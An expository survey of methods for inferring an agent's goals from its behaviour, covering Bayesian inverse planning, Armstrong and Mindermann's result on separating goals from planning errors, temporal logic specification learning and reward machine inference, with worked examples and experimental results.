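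Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 scenarios with 100 participants, each of whom saw eight. Participants could enter and remove as many guesses as they liked, and a correct word earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses. Some scenarios were easy to solve by completing fragments. Others had tempting completions that would have made the player's moves irrational, began with a misleading fragment, or spelled an uncommon word. Exact inference had to score every word the blocks could spell, up to 807 words. In the table, similarity is the overlap between a model's guesses and people's.

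| Method | Similarity to people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS (2 to 50 guesses) | 0.33–0.36 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |
| Proposals without inverse planning | 0.30–0.32 | 0.14–0.15 | under 0.01 |

Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44, so there is room for a better model. Inverse planning helped most in the scenarios with irrational completions, where both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than proposals alone.

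The comparison with exact inference is less clear. The researchers chose the proposal method from four candidates partly because it matched people most closely. With two of the others, similarity ranged from 0.29 to 0.33, about the same as exact inference. Small samples also give unstable results. With two guesses, the probability of the true word averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single run could easily miss the word altogether. With 50 guesses, the standard deviation fell to 0.05, and the algorithm was still more than seven times as fast as exact inference.

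A word becomes a candidate only if it completes a fragment that is already among the blocks, or one that the player seems to be uncovering a letter for, and the fragment must look like part of a familiar word. In the scenario whose answer was "chump", most people thought of "jump" or "hump" and missed the right word until the last step. Open-ended SIPS with two guesses did the same. Exact inference had "chump" on its list from the start, so it gave the word a noticeable probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior. Proposing a word late does limited harm because the algorithm scores it against all the earlier actions, but a word that is never proposed gets no score.

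An observer who proposed the maze agent's goals in this way would rely on the same kind of resemblance. Once the agent has picked up every key, an observer who knows that people often fetch tools before using them can easily complete the goal as "collect every key, and only then open chests." "Never open a chest" is harder to propose, because an agent can pursue it indefinitely without completing any part of it.

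### Language models as front ends

Inverse planning also needs a formal description of the environment, which people usually write by hand. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to produce it from a written account of a game show. In the game, a player called Alice heads for a gold, silver or bronze trophy, sometimes behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates the layout, the rules and Alice's actions into planning code. A conventional planner then computes the cost of reaching each trophy, and the Boltzmann-rational rule converts these costs into likelihoods.

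In 18 such scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated with the average ratings of human participants at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 alone and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone. In one scenario, a silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and a bronze one is five steps south. She walks four steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze, because she had walked past the silver trophy, but both language models chose silver. GPT-4 also did badly when a door opened only to keys of a different colour. These were early-2023 models with simple prompts, so the gap is weak evidence of how current models would do.

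NIPE received its three candidate goals in the text, so the language model did not have to invent any. Later systems use the language model for other steps. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) has it estimate the probability of each action given a goal and a belief, which removes the need to calculate costs. This helps when nobody can write down the rules of the environment. However, a language model has learned what people usually do, so its estimates may be poor for a goal that no person has. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises a related worry that deep learning networks in general may solve such tasks by shortcuts.

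*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the cost-based rule but lets the agent be wrong about the world. The observer infers a goal and a series of beliefs together. An agent that goes left at the junction may want keys, or it may want chests and believe they are on the left, and the observer cannot tell which from a single step. Allowing for mistaken beliefs makes the model more realistic but gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour.

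### Telling a goal from a planning error

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the extreme case of this difficulty, in which an observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans. They define a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so the agent's policy is $\pi=p(R)$. Their observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so further observation would not help. The observer still cannot rule out any reward function, because for every $R$ there is a planner that ignores it and returns $\pi$.

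The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. They showed that three absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing.
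- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-1$ for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The agent always does what it likes least.

The proof starts from the simplest combination that fits. A short program can run that combination's planner on its reward to obtain $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the three. Each is therefore longer than the simplest combination by at most a small constant, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly.

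An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. To see why, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$ for any planner $p$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. The two descriptions are also almost equally simple. In the Boltzmann-rational rule, reversing the planner changes the sign of $\beta$. With $\beta=-1$ at the junction, the step to the left raises "open chests" from 0.75 to 0.99.

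More mazes would not help, because the two descriptions agree in all of them. The observer has to assume something that behaviour can't reveal, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Every method in this section makes one such assumption, that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Using a small goal grammar adds another by excluding some rewards. The toy grammar's four predicates cannot express "do exactly what this policy does", so that reward is never a candidate.

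These assumptions rule out the absurd cases but leave harder ones. The trained maze agent collected far more keys than it could use. A competent agent that wants keys would do that, but so would an agent that wants open chests and has a habit, left over from training, of fetching every key it sees. If the habit is strong enough, both agents would take the same path in every maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a sensible account of a human being is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. They argued that human biases are intricate, that people's judgments of what is rational vary between and within cultures, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple theory. Critics reply that human behaviour is intricate too, and that the shortest program that produces it may be one that runs the person's real planner on their real goals. The absurd combinations would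 then need that program plus a few extra lines, so the real combination would be the simplest by a small margin. The critics add that the argument would also undermine physics. A law that merely listed every event in history would fit the data, yet physicists successfully use simplicity to choose between theories.

The comparison with physics is not exact. An observer can predict the agent from the policy alone, but dividing the policy into goals and mistakes requires extra information about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Unless some simple procedure can extract that information from the policy, a sensible account has to be longer than the policy by the length of that information. Nobody has found such a procedure, which is some evidence for the conjecture but not proof. The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture.

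Another reply is that people also talk about their mistakes. If somebody says "I should be exercising" while watching television, the observer learns more than they would from the behavior alone. But the observer must still assume that such remarks reveal what the person wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values shift with something as trivial as question order.

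The choice of planner also matters in ordinary cases. The 2020 experiments on SIPS included agents that planned differently from the model. In Block Words, SIPS ranked the true goal first 87% of the time when agents used the planning method it assumed, but only 43% of the time when they used a cruder one. In the maze of doors and gems, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when agents planned better than it assumed. An observer can therefore score the same goals with several planners to check whether the ranking depends on the choice of planner.

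## Inferring temporal logic formulas

In a maze with a key, an unlocked chest and a patch of lava, an agent's goal might be to touch the key before the chest and never touch the lava. If the predicates *key*, *chest* and *lava* are each true when the agent is touching that object, the goal can be written as "((not *chest*) until *key*) and (eventually *chest*) and (always not *lava*)".

If the state records only the agent's position, no reward for single steps can express the first part. The agent reaches the chest in the same state whether or not it has been to the key, so it must get the same reward. Someone who knows the goal can add a flag to the state for "has touched the key". An observer still inferring the goal doesn't know which flags to add, and recording the entire history makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

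A reward can include a penalty for touching lava, but the rest of the reward can outweigh it. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward to demonstrations in a gridworld where the agent had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. An agent that maximised this reward behaved correctly in the original layout. When the researchers removed one recharging tile and kept the reward, the path with the highest reward ran through the lava. A formula that forbids touching lava doesn't allow this trade-off, because a trajectory that touches lava fails whatever else it achieves.

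A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't rank the trajectories that satisfy it. It can't express "run as fast as possible," although "win the race" can sometimes stand in for that goal.

### The formula that fits everything

An observer inferring a formula from an agent's trajectories needs a reason to prefer something stricter than the formula "true", which every possible trajectory satisfies. Requiring the formula to fit all the agent's trajectories doesn't rule out "true", and preferring short formulas favors it, because no formula is shorter. Methods for inferring formulas differ mainly in where they get a reason to prefer a stricter one.

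### Templates and the size principle

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extended a method that they had introduced the year before. Its input is a set of demonstrations, which are trajectories from people or programs carrying out the task, and its output is a probability distribution over formulas. Every candidate is a conjunction of three kinds of clause:

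- Global clauses, such as "always not *lava*".
- Eventual clauses, such as "eventually *chest*", which can apply only under certain conditions.
- Ordering clauses, such as "(not *chest*) until *key*".

The designer supplies the predicates, the labelling function and the list of subtasks. The prior includes each possible global or eventual clause with probability 0.8 and draws the ordering at random. One version of the prior puts all the subtasks in a single chain, another allows several separate chains, and a third allows branching.

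The preference for demanding formulas comes from the size principle. When the data fit both a narrow hypothesis and a broad one, the narrow one gains, because data drawn from the broad one would often have fallen outside it. Shah and colleagues measure narrowness by counting clauses. A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. Treating the combinations as equally likely gives, for a demonstration $\xi$ that satisfies $\varphi_1$,

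$$\frac{P(\xi\mid\varphi_1)}{P(\xi\mid\varphi_2)}=\begin{cases}2^{N_1}/2^{N_2} & \text{if } \xi \text{ also satisfies } \varphi_2\\ 2^{N_1}/\epsilon & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

They set $\epsilon$ so that one demonstration that violates a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives a pair of formulas that shows the effect. A robot is learning to set a table. Under $\varphi_1$, it must never place the fork, must eventually place the bowl, and must not place the bowl until it has placed the plate. The formula $\varphi_2$ leaves out the last clause. Every demonstration that places the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas and doubles the odds in favour of $\varphi_1$. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 in $\varphi_1$ and 0.7 in $\varphi_2$, the probability of $\varphi_1$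 rises to 46% after one such demonstration, 77% after three and 93% after five. The formula "True" has no clauses, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of $\varphi_1$ against it by eight.

The 2019 experiments compared this clause-counting rule with a likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas alike. In a simulated task with points to visit in a fixed order and threats to avoid, the second likelihood favoured simple, uninformative formulas, while clause counting was better at recovering the complete goal. In another task, where only three of five points had a fixed order, the true formula was among the five most probable when there were ten or more demonstrations. The search drew 10,000 samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. It took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

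Clause counting can also favor formulas that include coincidences. Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a real dinner table. With the branching prior, the most probable formula required placing the fork before the spoon. The task didn't require that order, but 67 of the demonstrations followed it. In another test, an expert had marked 24 simulated air-combat exercises as meeting or missing each objective. For the objective of losing at most 25% of friendly aircraft, the inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which wasn't part of the objective but often happened in the exercises that met it.

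In the 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues let the robot test such clauses. It performs the task in the way whose acceptability is most uncertain, and the teacher accepts or rejects the result. For example, the teacher's verdict on placing the bowl before the plate would distinguish $\varphi_1$ from $\varphi_2$. In a study where people taught a robot to set a table, the inferred clauses had an average overlap of 0.86 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

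Asking people to write the formula themselves may work less well than inferring it from their demonstrations. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) describes an experiment with twelve conditions on where objects go. Formulas inferred from people's demonstrations included each condition more often than did the specifications those people wrote, whether as formulas or in plain English. Nine of the twelve conditions appeared in at most 20% of the written formulas. The conditions were spatial, so the result may not carry over to temporal ones.

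### Comparing the agent with chance

Counting clauses doesn't account for what is possible in the environment. In the original keys-and-chests game, an agent can't open a chest without a key, so adding "(not *opened*) until *holding*" to "eventually *opened*" rules out no possible trajectory. Clause counting still doubles the longer formula's odds with every demonstration.

The 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead asks how much more often the demonstrator satisfies a formula than an agent acting at random would. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $p$ the share that satisfy the formula and $q$ the probability that random actions satisfy it. If $p$ is at least $q$, the score is

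$$n\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right],$$

and the method rules out any formula for which $p$ is below $q$. For "true", both $p$ and $q$ are 1, so the score is zero. A formula that every demonstration satisfies scores $\ln(1/q)$ per demonstration. If each extra clause happened to halve $q$, this would give the same ratios as clause counting. In the keys-and-chests game, the redundant clause leaves $q$ unchanged and earns nothing.

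Computing $q$ exactly is #P-complete in general, so it is as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle. The search is therefore designed to compute $q$ rarely. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stronger formula scores at least as well, so the search can skip the weaker one.

In the test, a robot started with two rules, to recharge and to avoid lava. Five demonstrations showed a further rule, that an agent that steps in water must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A small grammar generated 930 candidates for this rule. The search found the right one in about 95 seconds, computing $q$ for 172 formulas.

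This likelihood fails when the environment is unpredictable, because it lets the modelled agent's choices depend on accidents that haven't happened yet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model of an agent that knows only the past. Among all such agents that succeed as often as the demonstrator, the model picks the one whose actions are otherwise as random as possible. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, the agent's policy is

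$$\pi(a\mid h)=e^{Q(h,a)-V(h)},\qquad V(h)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(h,a)}.$$

$Q(h,a)$ is the expected value of $V$ after action $a$. At the end of the episode, $V$ is $\theta$ if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The observer raises $\theta$ until the modelled agent succeeds often enough. If the formula is "true", every action is equally good, so the modelled agent acts at random and the model assigns purposeful behaviour a low probability.

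The calculation runs over histories rather than states. With four actions, two possible outcomes for each and ten steps, there can be $8^{10}$ histories, or about a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree of histories into a binary decision diagram, which merges branches with identical futures and skips choices that make no difference. For instance, once the agent has touched lava, it has failed whatever it does next, so the diagram replaces all later branches with a single outcome. For a given environment and a fixed automaton that tracks the formula, the diagram grows at most linearly with the episode's length.

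They tested the method on six demonstrations of the water-and-lava task, with a limit of ten steps. In one, the agent kept slipping and ran out of time. The table shows the log likelihood of the demonstrations under each formula, relative to "true".

| Formula | Nodes in diagram | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Eventually recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
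| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three | 577 | 27 |

Despite the failure, the demonstrations were about 160,000 times as probable under the real goal as under the runner-up. In a separate example with a single failed demonstration, the new model gave the intended goal more than three times the likelihood of "true", while the 2017 model ranked it last. But the researchers chose the eight formulas in the table themselves and left open how an observer should decide which formulas to score.

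### The smallest formula that separates good from bad

Exact learners search all formulas in order of size. Given a set of good trajectories and a set of bad ones, they return a smallest formula that every good trajectory satisfies and every bad one violates. Without bad trajectories, they could return the formula "true", which every trajectory satisfies.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes and builds on a method of this kind that Neider and Gavran introduced in 2018. The method turns the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a list of constraints on true-or-false variables. For a formula with $n$ symbols, some variables record which predicate or operator sits at each position and how the positions connect. Constraints ensure that the formula is well formed and has the right value on every trajectory.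 If the solver finds no solution, the learner tries a larger $n$.

The smallest formula may not be the intended one. In the earlier maze with two keys and one chest, one agent collected both keys and then opened the chest, while another opened the chest between collecting the two keys. Suppose the first trajectory is good and the second bad. "(Not *opened*) until *nokeys*" separates them with four symbols, but "eventually always *opened*" needs only three. The shorter formula means only that a chest opens on the last step.

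A second bad trajectory, from a maze with two chests, can rule this out. In it, the agent takes a key, opens a chest, takes the other key and opens the other chest, so the episode also ends with a chest opening. No formula of size three now works. The intended formula is among the smallest that do, but so is "eventually (*holding* and *opened*)", meaning that the agent opens a chest with a key to spare.

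*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a smallest formula is NP-complete even for restricted parts of temporal logic. Checking a proposed formula is quick, but no known algorithm finds a smallest one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Finding some formula that separates good trajectories from bad ones is easy, because a long enough formula can spell out every good trajectory step by step. But such a formula would reject any new trajectory, however well the agent did.

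Enumeration can still solve some problems if each formula is quick to test. A 2024 algorithm by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, designed for graphics processors, stores a formula's truth value at each step of each trajectory as a row of bits. It computes the row for a larger formula from the rows for its parts with a few fast operations. When two formulas have identical rows on all the trajectories, it keeps only one.

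This approach reaches its limit at about size eight. Bolt, a tool built by Bathie and colleagues, enumerates formulas up to a chosen size and then combines them using only "and" and "or". The second stage needs just one bit per trajectory, which records whether the formula is true at the start. Bolt was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of the benchmark tasks, and its formulas were as small or smaller in 98% of cases. The second stage doesn't guarantee the smallest formula, since a smaller one might use a temporal operator that Bolt no longer considers.

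These learners assume every recorded trajectory is correct, so one faulty sensor reading can rule out the right formula. Fahim and colleagues instead consider every version of a trajectory that differs from the recording in at most $k$ truth values, and require the formula to fit at least one. With four predicates and ten steps, each trajectory has 41 versions for $k=1$ and 821 for $k=2$. They report that their formulas are closer to the true ones than those of earlier methods when the data contain such errors.

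### Inventing the missing failures

An observer of a trained agent usually has trajectories but nobody to label them as good or bad. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents DISS, a method that guesses the labels and also addresses how to choose which candidates to score.

It searches for a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads the labels of a trajectory one at a time, moves between a fixed number of states and finally accepts or rejects. DISS repeats a cycle:

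1. Choose a small automaton that is consistent with the examples marked so far. At the start there are none.
2. Use the maximum causal entropy model to find where the agent's behaviour is surprising under that goal.
3. Invent a trajectory that branches off near that point, and mark it good or bad, whichever makes the agent's actual choice less surprising.

In the paper's example, an agent slips into water and detours to a drying tile before heading for a recharging tile. If its goal were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising. DISS therefore marks the direct route from the water to the recharging tile as bad. A SAT-based automaton learner then looks for small automata that reject this route. The search minimises the automaton's description length plus the surprise of the demonstrations, which amounts to Bayes' rule with a prior that favours short descriptions.

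Given the rules about lava and recharging, DISS found a probable automaton containing the drying rule in fewer than six cycles, from one incomplete demonstration. It also found the drying rule without being given the other rules, from two complete demonstrations. In both cases it found more probable automata than a search in order of size, even though that search examined many more distinct candidates. These results come from one task on an 8-by-8 grid, with simplified labels that left out blank tiles and repeated colours.

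The automata were not entirely right. Some situations affected the agent's behaviour so little within the 15-step planning horizon that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues could not tell the alternatives apart. They note that if a task includes avoiding lava, demonstrations in an environment without lava cannot reveal that requirement.

### What a template rules out

A template makes it practical to search over very long formulas. With five threats, five points to visit and a single chain of subtasks, the template of Shah and colleagues generates $2^5\times 2^5\times 5!=122{,}880$ formulas, many of them dozens of symbols long. A general grammar with the same ten predicates and the six operators of the toy grammar generates 353,430 expressions of size six alone. An exact learner would struggle to reach a goal such as "avoid these five places and visit those four in this order", which can be sampled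 directly from the template.

The template cannot express the drying rule exactly. Its closest ordering clause is "(not *recharge*) until *dry*", which would forbid an agent that never got wet from recharging until it had visited a drying tile. Demonstrations that go straight to the recharging tile violate this clause, so the method would tend to drop it and return "avoid lava and eventually recharge". Every demonstration satisfies that formula, so the fit would not reveal the missing rule.

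An ordering prior can also exclude the true formula. In the task where only three of the five points had a fixed order, the single-chain prior gave it a probability of zero. Shah and colleagues were able to leave that prior out of the test because they had written the goal themselves.

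## Inferring reward machines

The drying rule is easy to write as a small machine with two nodes, "dry" and "wet". Water moves the machine to "wet", and a drying tile moves it back to "dry". Recharging earns a reward of 1 in the "dry" node and nothing in the "wet" node. An agent that never touches water can recharge straight away.

This is a reward machine. It resembles the automata that DISS searches for, but it outputs a reward at every step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole trajectory. It can therefore rank successful trajectories, for example by giving a reward of 1 for delivering weak coffee and 2 for strong coffee.

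### The machine and its product with the environment

A reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set $U$ of nodes
- a starting node $u_I$
- a set of labels
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$, which gives the next node when label $\ell$ arrives at node $u$
- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\ell)$, which gives the reward for that step

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, explain the idea with a patrol task. In their setting, the labelling function $L$ assigns exactly one label to each state, so every square of a 4-by-4 grid belongs to room A, B, C or D. The agent moves one square at a time and occasionally slips into a neighbouring square. It has to patrol the rooms in the order A, B, C, D. If each completed round earns a reward of 1, the machine is:

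| Node | Label that moves the machine on | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | A | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | B | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | C | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ | D | $u_0$ | 1 |

Any other label leaves the machine in the same node and gives no reward. If the agent crosses three squares of room A, then one of B and one of C, the label history is AAABC, and the machine passes through $u_0,u_1,u_1,u_1,u_2,u_3$.

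Where the agent should go next depends on both its square and the machine's current node. In room B, it should head for C if the machine is in $u_2$, but for D if the machine is in $u_3$. The agent can therefore plan in the product of the environment and the machine, whose states are pairs $(s,u)$ of a square and a node. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the pair becomes $(s',\delta_u(u,L(s')))$ and the reward is $\delta_r(u,L(s'))$. Ordinary reinforcement learning works here because the reward depends only on the current pair and the next square. The node replaces a handmade flag such as "has touched the key".

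The patrol task has $16\times 4=64$ pairs of square and node. At most 48 of them can occur, because the machine changes node as soon as the agent enters the next room on its route. The agent chooses actions based on both the square and the node, but an observer sees only the square and its label and has to infer the nodes.

### Learning from observed rewards

Researchers first wrote reward machines by hand to specify tasks. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte et al., 2019) showed that an agent could learn the machine from experience by solving a discrete optimisation problem. A method from Xu et al. (2020) learns the machine and the agent's policy together.

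These learners see the reward at every step, which makes it much easier to tell nodes apart. If entering room D earns 1 after the history ABC but nothing after the history C, the two histories must end in different nodes. Noisy rewards can make this inference wrong. There may then be no machine that fits, or the learned machine may grow very large to account for the noise.

But to find out what goal a trained agent pursues, an observer has to work from the agent's behaviour rather than the reward signal. In the keys-and-chests maze, a reward machine learned from the training rewards would give reward only for chests, although the agent went out of its way to collect keys.

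### Different choices imply different nodes

Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,u_t))\big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how random it is. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in their examples. An agent of this kind has exactly one optimal policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions more.

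The observer knows the agent's prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action in every square after every label history that could have led there. If $\sigma$ is a label history and $\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma)$ is the node where it ends, then

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma)=\pi(a\mid s,\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma)).$$

The history affects the agent's choice only through the node, so two histories that lead to different action probabilities in the same square must end in different nodes. For example, an agent that has gone from A to B heads for C. If it has gone from A to B to C and then slipped back into the same square of B, it heads for D. The histories AB and ABCB therefore end in different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example.

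The converse doesn't hold, because two histories that lead to the same choices may end in different nodes where the agent happens to act the same way.

A SAT solver then looks for a machine that keeps every such pair apart. For each label $k$ it fills in a table $B_k$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$, and 0 otherwise. Every row must contain exactly one 1, so that each label always has one definite effect. Multiplying the tables traces a history $\sigma=k_1\dots k_l$ through the machine:

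$$v_\sigma=B_{k_l}^{\top}\cdots B_{k_1}^{\top}e_1.$$

Here $e_1$ marks the starting node, and $v_\sigma$ has a single 1 at the node where the history ends. For each negative example, the solver requires $v_\sigma$ and $v_{\sigma'}$ to have their 1s at different nodes.

The solver tries machines with one node, then two, and so on, and stops at the first size that works. A one-node machine has no memory, so a single negative example rules it out. Four nodes and four labels give $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill in the tables.

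The observer can shrink the problem by assuming the time spent in a room doesn't matter. Then, if a label moves the machine into a node, repeating the label keeps it there, and AAABC can be shortened to ABC. In the patrol task, this assumption cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to 0.8. But it also excludes goals such as "spend three steps in room A", so it is safe only if the observer knows duration is irrelevant.

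The last step is to infer the rewards. Once the nodes are fixed, the observer can read off the agent's policy for each pair of square and node, then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that make this policy optimal. The method requires the reward to depend only on the node and the label, and even then several sets of rewards may fit.

### How much history is enough

Even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour isn't always enough to identify its reward machine. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal policies lead to the same prefix tree policy. This includes machines that give the same rewards for every label history and machines that differ only in transitions the environment never triggers. Because the second case depends on the environment, two machines can be policy-equivalent in one grid but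 not in another.

The best the observer can hope for is a machine that is policy-equivalent to the real one. Shehab and colleagues proved that their method finds one if the observer knows the agent's choices after all label histories of length up to

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states in the environment and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a candidate machine separates the two histories in every negative example up to this length but fails to do so in a longer one. The agent then acts differently after the two longer histories, although the candidate puts both in the same node. If the real machine and the candidate run side by side as the agent moves, each step gives a combination of a square, a node of the real machine and a node of the candidate. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ such combinations, so a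 history longer than that must repeat one. Cutting out everything between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same square and the same two nodes. Repeating this brings both histories within the limit. The agent still acts differently after them and the candidate still puts them in the same node, so the candidate fails on a short negative example, which contradicts the assumption.

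For the patrol task, the formula gives $16\times 4^2=256$ steps. Even with only two possible labels at each step, there would be about $10^{77}$ histories of that length, too many for anyone to collect.

Histories of six steps were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, all of them the real one with its nodes renamed. There are six because the starting node is fixed and the other three can be named in $3\times 2\times 1=6$ ways. An observer who doesn't know the real machine can still conclude that it has been found, because longer histories only rule out more machines, never the real one, and all the remaining candidates are the same machine under different names. This conclusion depends on the limit of four nodes, since a larger machine might differ from the six only after longer histories.

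The layout of the environment affects how much history the observer needs. Shehab and colleagues' second example is a 3-by-3 grid with hallways between the rooms, so the shortest history that reaches $u_3$ is A, hallway, B, hallway, C instead of ABC. The theoretical limit falls to 144 because this grid has fewer squares, but they used histories of nine steps instead of six. They again recovered the real machine up to renaming.

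Another task used three coloured blocks and three piles, which allow 60 possible arrangements. The agent had to build three particular stacks in order. With a limit of three nodes and histories of nine steps, the solver found two machines, which are again the renamings of the real one.

### When success looks like failure

In their last example, Shehab and colleagues changed the block task so that the agent should build stack *a* and then stack *b* without passing through arrangement *d*. The real machine has four nodes:

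- a start node
- a node for having built *a*
- a success node, reached by building *b*, which pays 1 at every step for ever
- a stuck node, reached by passing through *d*, which pays 0.2 on the way in and nothing afterwards

Once the agent is in the success node or the stuck node, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. An observer sees the same random behaviour after "*a*, then *b*" as after "*a*, then *d*, then *b*", so no negative example can separate the two nodes, however long the histories are.

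When the histories were eight steps long and machines could have up to four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. Renaming the nodes accounts for a factor of at most six. The rest of the ambiguity arises because the agent's behaviour doesn't determine the role of the fourth node. Labels can move the machine back and forth between the two final nodes without any visible effect, or the spare node can duplicate an earlier one.

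With three nodes allowed, the solver found only one machine, up to renaming, and it uses the same final node for both outcomes. The usual procedure is to start from one node and stop at the first size that works. An observer who follows it would get this machine and never see the four-node ones.

The smaller machine can still account for the agent's preference for *b* over *d*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from the arrival at *b* onwards has a discounted value of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A three-node machine can instead give a one-time reward of 10 for reaching *b*, 0.2 for reaching *d*, and nothing after that. The agent then makes the same choices at every stage.

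But the three-node machine no longer distinguishes an agent that has succeeded from one that is stuck. Suppose the environment later gains a lever that ends the episode. An agent that pulls it in the success node loses a reward of 1 for every remaining step, while an agent that pulls it in the stuck node loses nothing. The real machine therefore predicts that the agent will avoid the lever more strongly after success, but the three-node machine predicts the same behaviour in both cases. The agent's behaviour before the lever appeared could not have revealed this error.

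In the earlier maze examples, preferring the simplest explanation sometimes produced a goal that a new trajectory could refute. Here the simplest machine is policy-equivalent to the real one, so only behaviour in a different environment can distinguish them. An observer who wants to predict behaviour in new environments would do better to keep some of the larger machines as candidates.

### Learning by asking questions

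An observer who can ask questions depends less on which data they happen to get. The classic method is L\*, an algorithm for learning automata that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner can ask a teacher whether a particular sequence is acceptable, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is right.

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used L\* to learn the structure of a task with several subgoals. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024), a teacher says which sequences of subgoals achieve the overall goal. The learner builds an automaton from the answers and then infers a reward for each pair of state and automaton node. Topper and colleagues object that the teacher's answers provide information about the reward that an observer of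 behaviour doesn't have.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) queries the agent's policy instead. The method starts from the candidate machines that fit short histories. It then looks for two longer histories that about half of the candidates send to the same node and the rest send to different nodes, and checks how the agent acts after each. If the agent acts differently, the method rules out the candidates that sent both histories to the same node, which are about half of the total. If the agent acts the same, no candidate can be ruled out.

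The test used a harder version of the patrol task, where the observer also has to learn the labels. Histories of six steps left 1,152 candidates. The method then checked at most 250 pairs of histories at each greater length. By length 13, it had reduced the candidates to 36 renamings of the real machine and labels in 96.6% of 30 trials. Checking random pairs instead left an average of 378 candidates.

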